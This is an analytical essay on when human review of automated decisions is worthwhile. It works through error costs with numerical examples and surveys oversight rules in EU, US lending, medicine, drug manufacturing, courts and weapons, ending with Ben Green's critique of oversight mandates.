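Errors that are noticed quickly do less damage. Suppose a fault in a welfare office's software causes 20 wrong decisions a week. If complaints expose the fault after two weeks, it has affected 40 claimants, but if that takes a year, it has affected 1,040. A long delay strengthens the argument for checking decisions before they take effect, but it also makes reviewers worse at checking, because they can't improve without learning which of their decisions were wrong. Loan officers, for example, don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

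The harm an error does depends partly on how likely the person affected is to get it reversed. Suppose fraud software wrongly blocks a customer's card. The mistake costs £5 if she phones the bank to have the card unblocked, and £100 if she doesn't. If 95% of such customers phone, the average cost is £9.75, so a £2 review of each block, even one that catches every error, is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of the blocks are wrong. If only half of them phone, the average rises to £52.50, and the review pays for itself at an error rate of about 4%. The department behind Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, could have cancelled any false debt, but in its pilots most people never contacted the department.

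Human review is more worthwhile when outputs are easy to check, but that ease doesn't make errors less serious. Some outputs are hard to check because nobody has settled what a correct one looks like. Relins and Birks point out that a face-matching program is either right or wrong about whether two images show the same person, while a language model's analysis of police intelligence has no such standard, so neither a supervisor nor a tester can count its errors. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until adequate evidence exists, and choose the simplest tool that will do the job. A force could often set and measure a narrower standard of its own, such as whether a summary mentions every witness who contradicts the main account, though meeting it would not make the whole summary trustworthy.

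A person can add information that was never recorded, but only if she has the time and the means to find it. Someone who reviews a card payment usually sees only the data that the software received.

When a system makes a million decisions a year, nobody can read them all, and one bad rule can harm thousands of people. But a large volume also makes testing easy. After about 300 cases in a row without an error, a tester can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, and a card company handles that many in moments. An army may never collect 300 comparable cases from real combat, and its opponents change their behaviour in the meantime. Nobody can show that software is better in such a field, although human judgement may be poor there too.

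Whether people can demand reasons from a human has little to do with how accurate an automated decision is. People can also need reasons without needing a human to provide them. A borrower who is refused a loan can use a list of reasons to correct her file, whether a person or a machine compiled it. A defendant who faces prison may also want a hearing before someone who could have decided otherwise.

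The table gives rough ratings for typical uses, but uses within a domain vary a lot. A hospital, for example, may have one program for appointment reminders and another for chemotherapy doses.

| Domain | When errors show | Can anyone undo them? | Cost of a check | Unrecorded information | Number of cases | Can the person demand reasons from a human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment advice | Hours to years | Often not | Low if the clinician can examine the patient | Much | Many | Yes, from the clinician |
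| Insurers' refusals of treatment | When a patient appeals | Partly, but the delay can do harm | Medium | Some | Very many | In some US states, a doctor must decide |
| Consumer credit | Months for loans, usually never for refusals | Mostly | Low for facts, high for the risk estimate | Some | Very many | Reasons in the US; a human on request in the EU |
| Welfare benefits | When a claimant objects | The money yes, the hardship no | Medium | Much | Very many | Usually on appeal |
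| Bail and sentencing | Months for release, usually never for detention | No | High | Some | Moderate | Yes |
| Police face matching | Hours to never | Not an arrest | Quick to do, hard to do well | Some, such as an alibi | Many | Yes, if it leads to a charge |
| Drug manufacture | Days, if a laboratory test covers the fault | Yes, until the batch leaves the factory | Low | Little | Many | No; the firm answers to its regulator |
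| Weapons | Minutes to never | No | Often no time for one | Much | Few | No; the commander answers to superiors and courts |

Drug manufacture is the easiest of these domains to leave to well-tested software, because a factory can hold a batch until the results are in. People most want a human check in the courts and in combat, where errors are irreversible, but checking is often hard to do well there because the reviewer has little time or rarely learns whether she was right.

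### Europe: a person able to intervene

The European Union's AI Act concentrates on what the overseer can do. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias, which overseers are expected to remain aware of.

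Awareness seems to be a weak remedy, because doctors who took a 20-hour course on language models still did worse when given faulty advice. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that users must catch. A supplier could perhaps comply by providing a clear screen, a training manual and a stop button, even if users rarely notice a mistake. A stricter reading of "effectively" would require evidence that users do notice mistakes, but no court has had to choose between the two readings because the duty has not yet started.

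The human oversight duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the new date for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement is 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations, alongside risk management and automatic logging. The delay gives companies more time to comply, but it is not evidence that lawmakers now think these uses need less oversight.

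For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the act goes further and requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The two may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the act's explanation that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person.

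Suppose face recognition software proposes 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong. A single checker approves 30 of the wrong matches and rejects 45 (5%) of the correct ones. If a second, equally good checker makes independent mistakes, requiring both to approve lets only nine wrong matches through but rejects about 88 correct ones. More suspects are missed and fewer innocent people are stopped, which is sensible if a wrongful arrest is the worse mistake. But if both checkers confuse the same faces, up to 30 wrong matches still get through. The checkers' independence therefore matters as much as their number, and a colleague who sees that the operator has already confirmed the match is hardly a separate check.

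The act allows an exception to its two-person rule where the stakes are often highest. According to Mishcon de Reya, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception may be reasonable for a border post with one officer on duty at night. But a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest, so the act's stated reason for the rule applies fully to police work.

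Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender relying on either of these exceptions can therefore let software refuse a loan, provided that a human reviews the refusal if the applicant asks.

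The word "solely" left a loophole, since a company could add a person who always agreed with the software. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

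The court considered the person's influence on the outcome rather than just her presence, and the EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" to make the same point. Influence is hard to prove. The court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement with the score would not necessarily mean that staff are careless. A better test would be to give loan officers some files with the score missing or deliberately wrong and see whether their decisions change.

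In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change would make automated lending easier to justify but keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

### American lending: reasons without a person

In the United States, a borrower who is refused credit has a right to be told why, but no right to have a human involved in the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. According to the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, though the rule doesn't fix how many. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that it is not enough for the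 lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

Software can produce such a list by itself. One method that the commentary accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed. If she scored 25 points below that average on existing debts, 10 below on length of residence and 5 above on income, the main reasons are her debts and her length of residence. If the notice cites a debt that she repaid years ago, she can correct the record. The notice therefore involves someone who has information the lender lacks, and it costs much less than having a reviewer check every file. It is less useful when the facts are right but the model scores them badly, because the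 brief reasons in the notice don't show the applicant whether her debts were given a sensible weight.

Newer models have made it harder to tell which factors affected a credit decision. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. Withdrawing an interpretation does not change the regulation, so lenders must still give reasons, but those with hard-to-explain models no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau would apply the regulation to them.

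Bank regulators mostly rely on people to check models rather than individual loans. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A bank should generally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need leaves no time for this, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank should compare its outputs with what happened.

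This approach suits a business with many cases and mostly reversible errors. In lending, its weak point is the comparison with outcomes, which selective labels distort. The guidance is also voluntary. The agencies say ignoring it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists the documents it rescinded at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

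Surprisingly, the agencies' definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging. Complexity makes errors harder to find, but it doesn't reliably predict how much harm they do.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. In November 2026, the OCC addressed these with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that, under an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence. The framework bases controls on a system's consequences rather than its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start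 payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

An illustrative four-tier scale puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. The tiers depend partly on several properties in the table, such as how serious and reversible a decision is and whether the bank can trace it well enough to explain a refusal to the applicant. Under the framework, a bank whose software makes an error might also identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independently verify that the bank has put it right, so that it would not depend on customers to complain.

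The OCC is more specific about human review than the AI Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), reports that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. Examiners may find oversight ineffective if staff approve large volumes of cases or have too little time to intervene. Weeks earlier, US regulators had been asking banks whether humans remained involved in key decisions, according to Reuters' sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could keep humans involved in those decisions and still not meet the framework's description of good review.

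Under the OCC's framework, a bank may take the degree of human oversight into account when it classifies a use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank could then add a reviewer and test the system less. The VITAL framework prevents this by rating the risk before counting human review. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, so its effect will depend on how examiners use it.

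### Medicine: whether a clinician can check the reasons

In the United States, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on how well a clinician can check its output. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

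The exemption could cover an alert that recommends dexamethasone, shows the patient's oxygen reading and cites the guideline. It does not cover software that analyses a mammogram, because the law excludes programs that process medical images. This matches how easily a doctor can check each output. She can compare an oxygen reading with a guideline in seconds, but she can't retrace how a program flagged a shadow as suspicious. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify either, because doctors have no time to review the basis for its output.

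The 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. Such software previously fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This is reasonable in itself, since inventing a second option would not help anybody, and a list of suggestions did not protect people from the model's errors in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

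A larger weakness is that the exemption depends on what the software shows, not on what clinicians do with it. In experiments, plausible explanations have misled clinicians, yet a supplier can qualify without showing that clinicians would notice a wrong recommendation. The FDA could ask for a small test of whether they catch planted errors, which would cost far less than a clinical trial.

Some American states require human oversight when health insurers deny claims. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. California has had a similar rule since 2025. Insurers can still automate approvals, where mistakes usually do patients less harm.

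How much such a law protects patients depends on the director's workload. A director who must review 500 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and can hardly judge them independently. Even with enough time, directors can be wrong, but the requirement gives patients an identifiable doctor whose judgement they can challenge. A state that also wanted fewer wrong denials could require insurers to have outside doctors re-examine a random sample of denials and publish the results.

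### Factories, courts and weapons

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed strict limits on AI in drug manufacturing in a draft of Annex 22, a new part of its manufacturing rules for medicines. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Language models and models that keep learning may be used only for less critical work, and only if qualified staff check that their outputs are suitable.

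The reason is how factories control quality. A manufacturer can test a camera system that inspects vials for cracks on thousands of vials with known defects, measure how many it misses and expect the same performance the next day. If the model changed every night, yesterday's test would be of little use in predicting today's performance. The draft also requires test data that developers have not used for training, and it calls for a system to mark a case as undecided when its confidence is too low.

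In the draft, human review is partly a substitute for testing. A manufacturer that tests a model less because an operator makes the final decision must keep records of the operator's work and may have to have every output checked. This rule is more transparent than most oversight rules because it states what the human check replaces. It would be even stronger if the manufacturer had to show that operators catch what the omitted tests would have found.

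Rules for using software in the courts depend less on its measured performance than on who should decide. The AI Act classifies software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but not software for purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments. Its preamble says that AI can support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that the sentencing judge had seen a risk score whose method the developer kept secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not as the determining factor, and required written warnings about their limitations.

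The bail studies give mixed evidence on whether judges or scores are more accurate, but the argument for a human judge does not depend on judges being more accurate. Punishment expresses a public judgement about a person's conduct, and the defendant can answer the judge, bring facts that are not in the file and appeal against the reasoning. A judge who adopts a score without understanding it gives the defendant little of this, and she cannot work out from a written warning how far to adjust the score.

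Weapons are an extreme case because a person may have no time to approve anything. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a human to approve every target. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and a crew member who had to confirm each interception would either do so without thinking or respond too late.

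The directive therefore requires much of the human judgement before a weapon is used. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, and the department must test them under realistic conditions. A commander can also limit where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kind of target. These decisions are weaker safeguards when the situation can change a lot after the last of them. Limits work well around a ship in open water, where few civilians are likely to be present. In a city, the right decision may depend on whether a family has just entered a building, which nobody can know when setting the limits a week earlier.

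### The objection that oversight laws protect bad systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that legal duties of oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally assume people can do what the law requires, such as recognising an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests they often cannot. The duty also lets an agency answer complaints that a risk score is unreliable by saying that an official makes the final decision. The agency can then keep using the score, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official rather than on the people who bought or built the system.

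Officials may also get worse at spotting errors over time. In Spatola's experiments, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola does not reject oversight, but he wants agencies to test whether people can still detect failures after using a tool for a long time and whether they can override it in practice. He also cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision formally made by a human.

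Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. Under this rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to show how officials could correct a risk score without seeing the reasons for it.

The strength of this objection depends on what the duty is for. If lawmakers want accuracy, Green is largely right, and it is a poor rule to require a reviewer without evidence of how many errors she catches. But people can also value human involvement because it lets them find out why they were refused, give their side, and hold somebody responsible for the result. These reasons still matter when the software is more accurate than the official, because an accurate system can wrongly refuse a claimant, and correct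 decisions for other people don't help that claimant.

An appeal can also correct errors that a routine check cannot, because the claimant brings new facts. Suppose 500 of an office's 10,000 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer who reads the same file as the software corrects 50 of them. If half of the remaining 450 people appeal and 80% of those succeed, appeals correct another 180. If only 1% appeal, that number falls to about four. In American marketplace insurance, people contest fewer than 1% of denied claims. An office that relies on appeals has to tell people its reasons, make it easy to object and, ideally, suspend the decision while someone reviews it.

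This reply defends appeals and answerable officials much better than it defends requiring an official to sign off on every case. An official who approves 500 files a day on the software's advice can't explain any of the decisions, so her approval adds as little accountability as it does accuracy. The reply also only partly answers Green's worry, because an agency can defend a bad system by pointing to an appeal process that rarely succeeds, just as it can by pointing to cursory human approval. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring agencies to publish how often reviewers and appeal bodies change decisions, and the error rate in a random sample of uncontested cases.
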